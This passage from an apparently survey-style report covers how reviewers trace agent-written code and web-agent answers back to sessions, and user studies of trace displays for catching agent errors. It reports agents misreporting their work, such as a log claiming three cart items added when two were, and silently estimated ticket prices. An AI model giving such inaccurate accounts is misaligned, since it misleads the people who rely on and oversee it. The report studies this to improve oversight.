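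Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, so it isn't exhaustive. But they argue that more benchmarks like the existing ones wouldn't fill the gap. Researchers would need to publish the correct links for each trace, along with sessions that others can replay.

Deciding which links are correct is difficult. In the shop session, the agent read sales.csv in step 1 and patched clean.py in step 5. One person might say the patch depended on what the agent learned from sales.csv, while another might link it only to the duplicates in clean.csv. Wang and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this, such as accepting more than one reasonable graph or giving less weight to links that annotators disagree about.

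They also recommend separate scores for recorded and inferred links, because a single score can hide poor performance on the difficult links. Suppose 200 of the 234 links in the AgentTrails sample were simple filename matches. If the system found all of those but only half of the other 34, it would still have found 93% of the links overall.

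## From a changed line of code to the agent session that wrote it

AgentTrails starts with the log of a session the reviewer has already chosen. But a developer who finds a suspicious line of code may not know which session to open, because the file can contain the work of many sessions and several people, and the line may be months old.

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that saves changes in batches called commits. Its blame command finds the commit that last changed each line. The blame view on GitHub, a code-hosting site, also lists each commit's author, description and date, according to GitHub's *Viewing and understanding files*. These details don't show what someone asked an agent to do, which tool call made the change or whether a test ran afterwards.

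### Three record formats

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard from the maker of the Cursor code editor. A record can contain an ID, a time, the commit, the tool and a list of files. Each file entry lists the conversations that contributed to it. Each conversation can have a web address, a contributor type (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the model's name and one or more line ranges. Cursor's example attributes lines 42 to 67 of parser.ts to conversation 12345 and the model Claude Opus 4.5. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by another maker of coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the standard's supporters.

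Much of the record is optional. Cursor's minimal valid example has neither a commit nor a conversation address, so a tool can follow the standard and still give a reviewer nothing to open. Each tool also decides where to keep the records. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, writes them to a folder in the developer's home directory and can share them through Git notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it.

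Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, always attributes code line by line. It takes a snapshot before and after each of the agent's edits and shell commands. It credits changes made during these tool calls to the agent and changes made outside them to the developer. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the snapshots into a Git note that lists which lines each session wrote in each file. The sample note in *git-ai*, the project's introductory page, also lists each session's agent, model, human user and the address of the conversation, which is stored outside Git.

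Entire, whose logging tool supplies the SWE-chat sessions, links whole commits to sessions instead. When a developer commits, the tool saves a checkpoint with the prompts, the transcript, the tool calls and a list of changed files. It stores the checkpoint in the repository, separately from the code's history, and adds the checkpoint's ID to the end of the commit message. Entire's *Checkpoints* gives the example "Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7". A session can produce several checkpoints, and several sessions can contribute to the same one.

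Instead of keeping a separate record, a team could write the prompts and the agent's responses into the commit message, along with the tool and model, as Spinellis (2026) proposes in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*. In his example, the user asks for a small space below a title and then for a larger one. These messages are easy to read and hard to lose, but the responses are the agent's own account of its work, and the example contains no tool calls to check them against.

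### From line 14 to the tests

In an example from Git AI, the note on a commit called "add auth" records that session_1 wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of src/auth.ts, and session_2 wrote lines 9 and 22–30. Suppose line 9 now looks wrong, and developers have since added five lines above it, so it is line 14 in the current file.

1. **Line to commit.** The reviewer runs blame on line 14. Git returns the "add auth" commit and the line's original number, 9.
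2. **Commit to session.** The note on that commit assigns line 9 to session_2. A reviewer who looked up the current number, 14, would open session_1 by mistake.
3. **Session to tool call.** According to Git AI's *Changelog*, newer notes link each line to the exact tool call that produced it. With an older note, the reviewer has to search session_2 for the edit that inserted the line.
4. **Back to the reason.** The reviewer reads the prompt that led to the edit and checks which files the agent had opened by then.
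5. **Forward to the tests.** The reviewer looks for test commands after the edit, then for any edits after those tests.

None of the three formats has a field that connects an edit to a later test, so the reviewer has to read the session for the last step. As with the guard in the NetworkX change, tests that ran before session_2 added lines 22–30 don't cover the finished file. If session_1 was still editing the same file, session_2's log may look complete even though its tests ran on code that session_1 later changed, so the reviewer would have to put the entries from both logs in time order. Tests that a server runs after the commit won't appear in either log.

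Entire's *Investigate Why Code Exists* traces a line of code in a sample game back to the agent session behind it. Players can open the leaderboard from a menu, but line 279 of one file also lets them open it directly from a web address. A developer who wants to tidy the code needs to know whether this is deliberate. Entire's blame command marks the line's commit as "MX", meaning it mixed agent and human work, and another command returns the checkpoint, session and original prompt. The developer then has Entire generate an explanation and asks agents to investigate the direct link. The agents conclude that it is deliberate.

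The prompt is good evidence of what someone asked for. The explanation and the agents' conclusion are inferences, which the developer can check against the prompt. It remains unclear who wrote line 279, because Entire applies the "MX" label to every line in the commit.

### What breaks the link

Git identifies a commit by a hash, which changes whenever someone rewrites the commit. Developers do this often. A rebase reapplies commits on top of newer code, and a squash combines several commits into one. Other common events leave the commit alone but make the line's origin harder to find. The three formats handle them like this:

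| Event | Agent Trace | Git AI | Entire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebase | Sets no rule, and a record based on a Git hash still refers to the old commit | Rebuilds the notes for the new commits | Keeps the link, because the ID is in the commit message |
| Squash | Sets no rule | Merges the notes | Keeps the link if the new message includes the old IDs |
| Later reformatting | Blame leads to the formatting commit | Tries to carry the original attribution forward | Blame leads to the formatting commit |
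| Human edits before the commit | Can label a range "mixed" | Separates the human's lines from the agent's | Labels the whole commit |
| File written by a script | Leaves this to each tool, but suggests comparing files before and after the script runs | Credits the session and the shell command | Can still link the commit to the session |

Cursor partly addresses the problem of moved code by letting a record include a hash of each line range, so a tool can recognise the same text elsewhere in the file or in another file. An ordinary hash won't match after a formatter changes the text, even if the program still behaves the same way. Rebases are easier to handle in Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, because each change keeps the same ID. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* demonstrates how to get from a line to its session. One command finds the line's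 change ID, a text search finds the matching record, and the record contains the session's address.

Entire's ID in the commit message serves much the same purpose for Git, but accounts differ on whether it survives a squash. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, the company's own description, lists squashing among the operations that a link can survive. Danjou, in *How Entire works under the hood*, found that if someone squashes a proposed change with five commits while merging it, all five IDs disappear. Both can be right, since the ID is ordinary text that the new commit message may or may not include. Even if all five IDs survive, the reviewer has to search five checkpoints for the origin of one line.

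Git AI's task is harder because it tracks individual lines. After a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and matches the code to its original session, even if a developer changed the code while resolving a conflict. A captured link can therefore become an inferred one. The matching can also fail. According to the changelog, some teams lost attribution under heavy load, so the developers rewrote this part of the program. In repositories that received about 1,000 commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the server, and the developers added a separate store for such projects. The current documentation still lists gaps, including files that a developer renames with `git mv`.

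In earlier versions of Git AI, running a formatter could cause an agent's lines to be credited to a human. The standard setup for Claude Code also took snapshots only around the editing tools, so a file that a script generated would have looked like human work. Git AI now tracks shell commands too. If an agent runs a command that generates a database migration (a file of changes to the database's structure), the note credits both the session and the command.

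A line with no agent record isn't necessarily human work. When several coding agents renamed their editing tools, Git AI stopped tracking edits made with those tools, without warning, until it was updated. If a commit has no agent data attached, Entire labels it "HU", for human, but the data would also be missing if the logging tool had failed. Agent Trace's label "unknown" is more accurate for lines with no agent record.

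Entire cites these problems as its reason for not offering durable line-level attribution, which would need repair wherever history changes. A link to the commit is less precise but can fail in fewer ways. A team could reasonably keep both and use the commit ID to find the session when the line ranges are missing or doubtful.

### How much agent code survived

For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues downloaded each project's Entire checkpoints, matched them to commits, and then worked out which of the agent's lines the developer kept.

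They compared the files before the agent's changes, after each change and in the commit. A program replayed the agent's edits in order and labelled every line as either original or written by the agent. This gave two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines left when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces ten of them with ten new ones, and the developer commits 66. The agent has produced 110 lines, so coding efficiency is 66/110, or 60%. The survival rate is 66/100, or 66%, because it excludes the ten lines the agent itself replaced.

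The actual figures were close to these, at 59.4% and 65.4%. Most of the loss came from agent code that developers chose not to commit. Some of that code may have survived in another form, such as a rewrite in a different file. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit. Four reappeared with few changes, and the other four were somewhat similar to the committed code.

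Deleted code isn't always wasted, since an agent may write a temporary script to investigate a bug. Code can also survive without anyone having checked it. Coding efficiency was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, compared with 55.9% where the developer and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the difference could come from better code or from less scrutiny. An automated scanner also flagged more possible security flaws introduced by commits from the agent-written sessions, at 0.47 per 1,000 added lines compared with 0.15.

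The averages depend on which sessions the researchers could use. Only 47.7% of sessions could be linked clearly enough to committed lines, partly because one session can contribute to several commits and one commit can include work from several sessions. SWE-chat also lacks abandoned sessions, which probably makes agents look more efficient than they are. Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the April and September releases of the data, but this doesn't show how much agents improved, because the mix of projects and coding agents also changed.

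The replay follows only tool calls that edit or write files, so it could also miss code that an agent generated with a shell command. Shell commands made up more than 45% of all tool calls, but most handled files or Git rather than generating code.

The data also suggests when a commit-level link is precise enough. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the committed code, so labeling the whole commit is nearly as informative as labeling each line. In another 33.9%, the developer and the agent both contributed, so a reviewer would need line ranges to separate their work.

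### GitLab's session records

Some companies need to find sessions without starting from a line of code. GitLab, which hosts software projects, has a beta dashboard that shows which agents ran in a group of projects, who used them and which projects the agents worked on. It covers GitLab's own agents and outside agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

A reviewer can open any session by one of GitLab's own agents and see the developer's prompt, the model, the tools the agent called, the project it changed and any MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data. The reviewer can download a copy that nobody can alter, or send the events to the company's security-monitoring system. For outside agents, a setup command installs hooks for Claude Code, and a background job can send Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes.

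This suits an auditor who asks who ran an agent and what it did. But GitLab describes links to projects rather than to individual lines of code, so a developer with a suspicious line would still need something like Git AI's notes to identify the session. An unalterable copy also can't include anything that wasn't recorded in the first place. If nobody has run the setup command on a developer's computer, sessions with outside agents on that computer presumably won't appear.

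### Whether to keep the conversation

A stored conversation is mainly useful because it can explain a decision that the code doesn't. In an example from Git AI's own code, someone asks why the program doesn't send usage data directly through a monitoring service's toolkit. An agent with only the code can describe how the files fit together, but one that also has the transcript can answer that the developer had said sending data mustn't delay the program's exit. However, a one-line comment in the code would have given everyone the same reason without a stored transcript. The transcript is more useful when nobody knew at the time that the decision would need explaining.

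Saving transcripts can expose sensitive information, because people type things into a conversation that they would never put in a commit, and agents read files that may contain passwords or customer data. In Entire's usual setup, anyone who can read the repository can read its checkpoints, which means everyone if the repository is public. The tool removes suspected secrets before it saves a transcript, but it can miss short passwords and doesn't scan images, including screenshots of customer records. The filter for personal data is off by default. Entire advises against relying on redaction alone and recommends a private repository for sensitive work. A public project can send its checkpoints to a separate private repository.

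Git AI avoids some of this by keeping conversations outside Git, but that can make them harder for a reviewer to open. For individual users, the transcripts stay on the developer's computer. On the company's hosted platform, only the person who created a session can now read the raw transcript. A colleague might trace a line of code to the right session and still have to ask its creator what happened.

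Storage is a smaller problem, but it grows because Entire's checkpoint branch accumulates every developer's sessions, including experiments and abandoned changes. Danjou found no policy for deleting old ones. Deleting sessions after a set period would limit both the storage and the harm from a leak, but a reviewer may need the session behind a line of code long after its author has forgotten it.

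Teams can set different access rules for different parts of a session. To check whether a test ran after an edit, a reviewer needs the tool calls, their results and their order, but not the developer's prompts. A team could let every reviewer see the tool calls and results, after removing secrets from the results, and restrict the conversation to people investigating a particular problem. Reviewers without the conversation couldn't immediately see why the code exists, but they could still check what the agent did to it.

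## Three user studies of error-finding with Magentic-UI

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each to see whether a web agent's trace helps users notice a wrong answer. With the display the researchers designed, people found errors somewhat faster but didn't find more of them, and those who missed an error felt surer of their judgement.

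The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source system from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and work with files. Users can edit its plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. In an example from *Magentic-UI* (2025), an employee booking a shuttle corrects the booking link in the plan, picks a different seat in the agent's browser and approves the booking. The interface lists the planned steps, every action and a summary of each group of actions. It shows the live browser and, later, screenshots beside this text.

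All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they may have been better at finding errors than most users.

### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time:

- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart. One of nine completed attempts was wrong.
- Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save them to a file. Five of ten were wrong.
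- Work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets, if they went four times a year. Ten of twelve were wrong.

These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They measure the person and the agent together, since participants could change the plan or try again. The scoring was also generous. Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but the researchers accepted four others as reasonable.

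In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Over four visits, a $5 error in one child's ticket changes the result by $20, which is too little to make the result look wrong.

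The answer also depended on choices the question left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the maximum and the weekend price. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

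Many participants focused on the final result or checked further only if something in it looked unlikely, much like the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive.

Participants also differed over what counted as an error. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

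### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished tasks and judged each answer correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information available. The full trace stayed open beside each display.

The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The citation display justifies the answer and outlines the process in a short text with underlined phrases. The specification display has a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions behind it. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family won't bring guests. In all three displays, clicking an item opens screenshots with the relevant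 part highlighted.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification had the best results, but each display was tested with different tasks, so some answers may have been easier to judge. The wrong answers shown with the flowchart were about hikes in Yellowstone and a file of the dog genome. One of those shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 metres of a Manhattan park offers a class before 7 a.m., which a reader might doubt with any display. The scoring also varied, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown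 with each of the other displays.

People also spent longer with the specification, partly because they struggled to relate its checklist to what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Rereading the trace may have helped them as much as the checklist did.

On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four options. But the eight people asked which option would best help them validate an answer ranked it first because of its detail.

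### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In the second study, the clearest reason for it was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Six participants gave this reason for accepting a wrong answer, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

An agent can follow sensible steps and still carry one out badly. For the aquarium question, a flowchart might show the agent looking up daily prices, looking up the pass price, multiplying by four and subtracting, as a careful person would. But the agent estimated the youth price in the first step, and the chart would look the same if it had found the real one. Developers who check only an agent's plan can miss the same kind of error.

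A flowchart is better for spotting steps that the agent left out. The Yellowstone question asked for hikes recommended by people with children, and one participant found the error by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether a hike's reviewer had a child. This suggests a limited use for such displays, in which people look for missing steps first and then open the evidence for the steps that are there.

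The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. Four participants mentioned that it was there when they accepted a wrong answer, and one said the display contained the information they would have relied on. When several screenshots supported one point, some people didn't open all of them. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed something.

### A checklist linked to the trace

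The third study tested a display that combined the full trace with a specification. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the highlighted text and screenshot behind it, and could also open the original website. The display also included a short citation-style summary, which most people ignored.

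Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a recreation of Magentic-UI's original trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with displays, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the second study. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The answers came from real runs with GPT-5, now an old model.

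Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original trace (72.9%) and 37 of 48 with the linked display (77.1%). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express the difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the results and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

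The breakdown is more informative. The counts below are calculated from the averages the researchers report, with the original trace first and the linked display second. Confidence is rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Answer and judgement | Number of judgements | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 → 13 | 3.54 → 4.23 | 271 → 230 seconds |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 → 11 | 3.64 → 4.82 | 252 → 234 seconds |
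| Right answer, accepted | 22 → 24 | 5.05 → 4.71 | 208 → 211 seconds |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 → 0 | 1.50 → none | 151 seconds → none |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because people accepted two right answers that people using the original trace had rejected. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but the new display was meant to help people find errors.

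The linked display may have helped participants find errors faster. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took about 41 seconds less with the linked display. The effect was medium-sized (g = −0.65), but its interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so there may be no real difference. Over all 48 judgements per display, the average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds (g = −0.29, interval −1.95 to 1.26).

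Confidence rose more among people who missed an error, from 3.64 to 4.82 (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The interval barely excludes zero, and each average comes from 11 judgements. The calculation treats these judgements as independent, although the same 12 people made them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

If the rise is real, people lose a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of the mistakes. With the linked display, people were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong.

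The study may underestimate how much a good display could help. Many participants repeated the task themselves on the web, which would have narrowed the difference in results between the displays. In everyday use, people may not make that effort, especially for a small purchase, so whether they catch errors would depend more on the display.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest, and nine of them checked things like the arithmetic. One wrong answer gave the saving from annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art as $195 instead of $265. If the agent had started from a wrong ticket price, redoing the arithmetic would have confirmed the $195.

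### Green ticks for unmet requirements

The researchers made the checklist and its annotations by hand, following the agent's own account even where it was false. If a requirement was incorrectly described as met in the trace, they gave it a green tick.

A tick therefore meant that the agent had reported meeting the requirement, but a reader could easily think the requirement had been met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these prominent ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. They didn't test the display without the ticks, so this is a plausible guess.

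This problem affects any display built from an agent's own reports, including Graph of Trace. In the pizza order, a checklist based on the log would have ticked all three items, while one based on the cart page would have marked one as missing.

A safer checklist would take its requirements from the user's request and check each one against evidence the agent didn't write, such as the final state of the cart. A requirement supported only by the agent's statement should get a question mark. A long task would have many question marks, but they would show the reviewer what still needs checking.

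The third study therefore shows what can happen when the agent's mistakes reappear in a clearer format, but it provides little evidence about how well a checklist would work if its ticks were independently checked. A fully automated version might do worse than the one in the study, because the software could add its own mistakes.

### What links to evidence cannot show

Even if the ticks are accurate, a reviewer could follow every link and still accept a wrong answer, because the links lead only to what the agent saw or did.

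Reviewers can miss an error if they check only the sources the agent consulted. In the third study, the agent was asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours long on a particular streaming service. It answered that no film fitted, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. If the agent never looked at that film, a reviewer could open the evidence for every film it rejected and find no mistake. Another answer named only one member of Apple's board when the correct list had three. The evidence for that name could be perfect, but the reviewer would have no evidence to open for the two missing names.

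To check whether an agent's search was complete, a reviewer needs to start from an independent list, such as all of Adjani's films or the whole board, and see which entries the agent considered, much as an auditor tests for completeness. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), on agents that write research reports, points out that a report can cite its sources accurately and still rely on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One participant reported being able to check "certain facts" but not whether the search was complete.

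**Information not found.** The missing youth price is an example of information the agent couldn't find. In such cases, an agent may leave a gap, report the failure or fill in an estimate. If it estimates, the final sum looks as complete as if the agent had found the figure. In the second study, one participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find. This is why the third study's display had separate symbols for unknown and contradicted requirements. The yellow question mark works only if whoever fills in the checklist recognises that the information is missing.

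The agent never stated its assumptions about where the family lived. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the same family didn't. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers, with correct links to the prices, would have no reason to suspect that the assumption depended on the design of the website.

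*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes the same risk in research agents. If a question leaves something out, the agent may give a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without any sign that information was missing. A list of assumptions helps, but it may be incomplete. Two participants in the third study suspected this when the list was very short or empty.

### Showing the paths not taken

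Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing users more of what the agent didn't do, such as dead ends and the results of alternative choices. They also propose letting users edit the requirements and assumptions, change one step without restarting the whole task, and ask questions about the trace. To reduce overreliance, they suggest prompts that make people think before accepting an answer. Later studies have tested some of these ideas, though not all on the same kind of task.

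In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit from seeing alternatives. In their opening example, a teacher's agent prices aquarium tickets assuming that all the pupils are state residents. A display of alternatives would also show the price for non-residents, so the teacher could choose between the two without having thought of residency beforehand.

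The experiment used data analysis, where analysts can make different defensible choices and get different results. Each of 48 people considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for the other they saw three or nine. They gave their own estimate before and after. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

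weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (displayed result − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result a weight 0.28 lower (interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final estimates were also closer to the median of all the analyses.

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and reported more mental effort. Nine analyses seemed to reduce the weight slightly more than three did, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and three may be enough for many purposes. Without such a display, people are unlikely to come up with the alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model.

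The test conditions favoured the idea. The single analysis always had the most extreme result in the set, so there was a lot of overreliance to correct. Experts also designed the alternatives, which an agent would have to generate in practice. Every analysis was defensible, so the experiment measured whether people took one answer too seriously, not whether they could find an error. Still, this is the most direct evidence that showing what an agent didn't do can change a reviewer's judgement.

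### Finding the unstated choices

Software must be able to identify assumptions to display them automatically. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* For one part of the test, they took 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and cut each off before the user objected. A model then had to identify the decision the user should check. In one example, the agent's cleanup of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

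The best model scored 0.518 out of 1 for describing the right decision, even with a graph that organised the trace. The best score for finding at least one correct piece of evidence was 0.61. Three models that worked from the original trace did worse on long sessions, and their average evidence score fell from 0.667 on the shortest third of the inputs to 0.422 on the longest third.

In another part, Sun and colleagues deleted requirements from the description of a program and asked models to find where the code made choices that the description no longer specified. The best score was 0.558, on a measure that penalises both missed choices and false ones. Newer models may do better, but a display built on the models tested would leave out many choices, and a reviewer might think a short list meant there was little to check. The coding sessions may also be the easier cases, since a user had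 eventually noticed the decision in each one.

People don't all want to see the same choices either. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes SIDECAR, which shows an agent's decisions as it works. One user said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Another, who was making a sign-up list, had deliberately left most of those decisions to the agent and would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font. A list of every assumption could become as tiring to read as the original trace, so it needs a way to put the important ones first.

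### Live pages and prompts to think

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as interactive pages with the same search terms and filters. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location on the page and see the correct results. This is close to the proposal to fix one step without repeating the task.

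Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary list of source links for four others. Both versions included the agent's steps. To succeed, participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice an error. They succeeded in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL (82.1%) and 42 of 56 without it (75.0%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, they succeeded in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Successful checks took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

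Much as in the linked-checklist study, participants took less time and were more confident, but showed no clear gain in accuracy. The cause may also be similar. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted its answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

HANSEL can make it clear when an agent has answered without looking anything up. One agent, asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from its general knowledge. In that case, HANSEL would display no evidence pages, which is hard to overlook. It would help less with the aquarium, because the agent visited a relevant page before estimating the youth price.

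The evidence for prompts that make people think is less clear. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), published shortly before the Magentic-UI studies, describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed plans and drafts written by an AI system, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth had no prompts.

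People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group without prompts. The assumptions group also had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without prompts. Until someone resolves this conflict, it would be premature to add questions about assumptions to every review.

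A simpler change would be to ask reviewers how thoroughly they checked as well as how confident they are. Dissanayake and colleagues collected both ratings in the laboratory study of hidden defects in code. Confidence hardly differed between defects that people fixed and ones they missed, but thoroughness averaged 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for the ones they missed. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The rating is useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't necessarily check more than others.

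## AgentGUI and VibeTrace: two tests of trace displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the linked checklist for Magentic-UI made people more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy. Two other displays, AgentGUI and VibeTrace, helped people answer questions about a trace faster and more accurately. But those participants were given set questions, so they knew what to look for, whereas the Magentic-UI participants had to judge whether an agent's answer was correct.

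### AgentGUI: several views of one session

AgentGUI is an open-source program for watching and directing agents that run for a long time. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, present it as a pixel-art office in which each agent has a desk. (This Zhao is not the one who wrote *GRADE*.) A user who opens a desk can look at the session in several ways:

- The activity feed lists events in order and gives the agent's reasoning, its messages, its tool calls and their results a different appearance.
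- The overview is a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity.
- The console shows the commands the agent ran, with a separate log of each call to the language model.
- The files tab previews what is in the agent's folder.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe a link from a file to the action that wrote it, so a reviewer who starts with the file would probably have to search the feed for that action.

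Researchers at ETH Zürich built AgentGUI and tested it on eight people. Each person read two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the web interface that comes with the agent used in the study. In one trace the agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. The researchers recorded two sessions of each task so that the result wouldn't depend on one odd trace. Half the participants started with AgentGUI.

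Each trace had 14 or 15 questions about the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, the commands it ran and any problems during the run. Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). They also found the work less demanding and less frustrating with AgentGUI.

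These p-values come from a test that assumes the two interfaces are equally good, so each person's difference could just as easily have gone the other way. With eight people there are 2⁸, or 256, possible patterns. Six of them give a time difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value for time is 6/256, or 0.023.

People answered all five types of question faster with AgentGUI, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Questions about the agent's use of time took 59 seconds less (p = 0.008), and questions about its output files took 74 seconds less (p = 0.023). A p-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible with eight people and means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI. A strict correction for testing five types of question would lower the significance threshold to 0.01, which the result for output files would not meet.

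The result for time is also the least surprising, because AgentGUI draws durations on a chart, while dashboard users have to work them out from message timestamps. The chart is convenient, but the result doesn't show that people understood the session any better.

Zhao and colleagues caution that one low score, 50% with the dashboard, affected the accuracy result. The other seven dashboard scores average about 84%, so without the low score the gap would be closer to nine points than 13. They also acknowledge that the group was small and rather homogeneous.

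The dashboard was a reasonable baseline, though not a demanding one. Nous Research's *Hermes Web Dashboard*, which documents a later version, describes a tool for managing an agent's settings, passwords and scheduled jobs as well as its sessions. The sessions page shows the full message history, coloured by who or what produced each message, with collapsible tool calls and a search across all messages. If the tested version was similar, it gave participants much more help than a raw log would. Both interfaces also contained the same kinds of information. The study therefore gives some evidence that AgentGUI is easier to consult than an ordinary transcript viewer, but it can't show how AgentGUI compares with another display designed for review, such as LEDGER's graph.

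The quiz also told participants where in each interface to find the relevant information. This made the comparison fairer to people who had only five minutes to learn each interface, but it removed a large part of a reviewer's job, which is working out where to look for a problem.

### VibeTrace: cards, links and restarts

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an add-on for the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Before designing it, Yan, Lei and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for over a year: eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers.

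The interviewees wanted to know how an agent had divided up a task, which tools it had used and what state the work was in along the way, but they doubted agents' own summaries. Existing traces often showed what the agent claimed to have done, without evidence they could check, and they preferred a display based on observable actions. They also complained that logs showed a failed command but not the cause, so they had to debug it again themselves.

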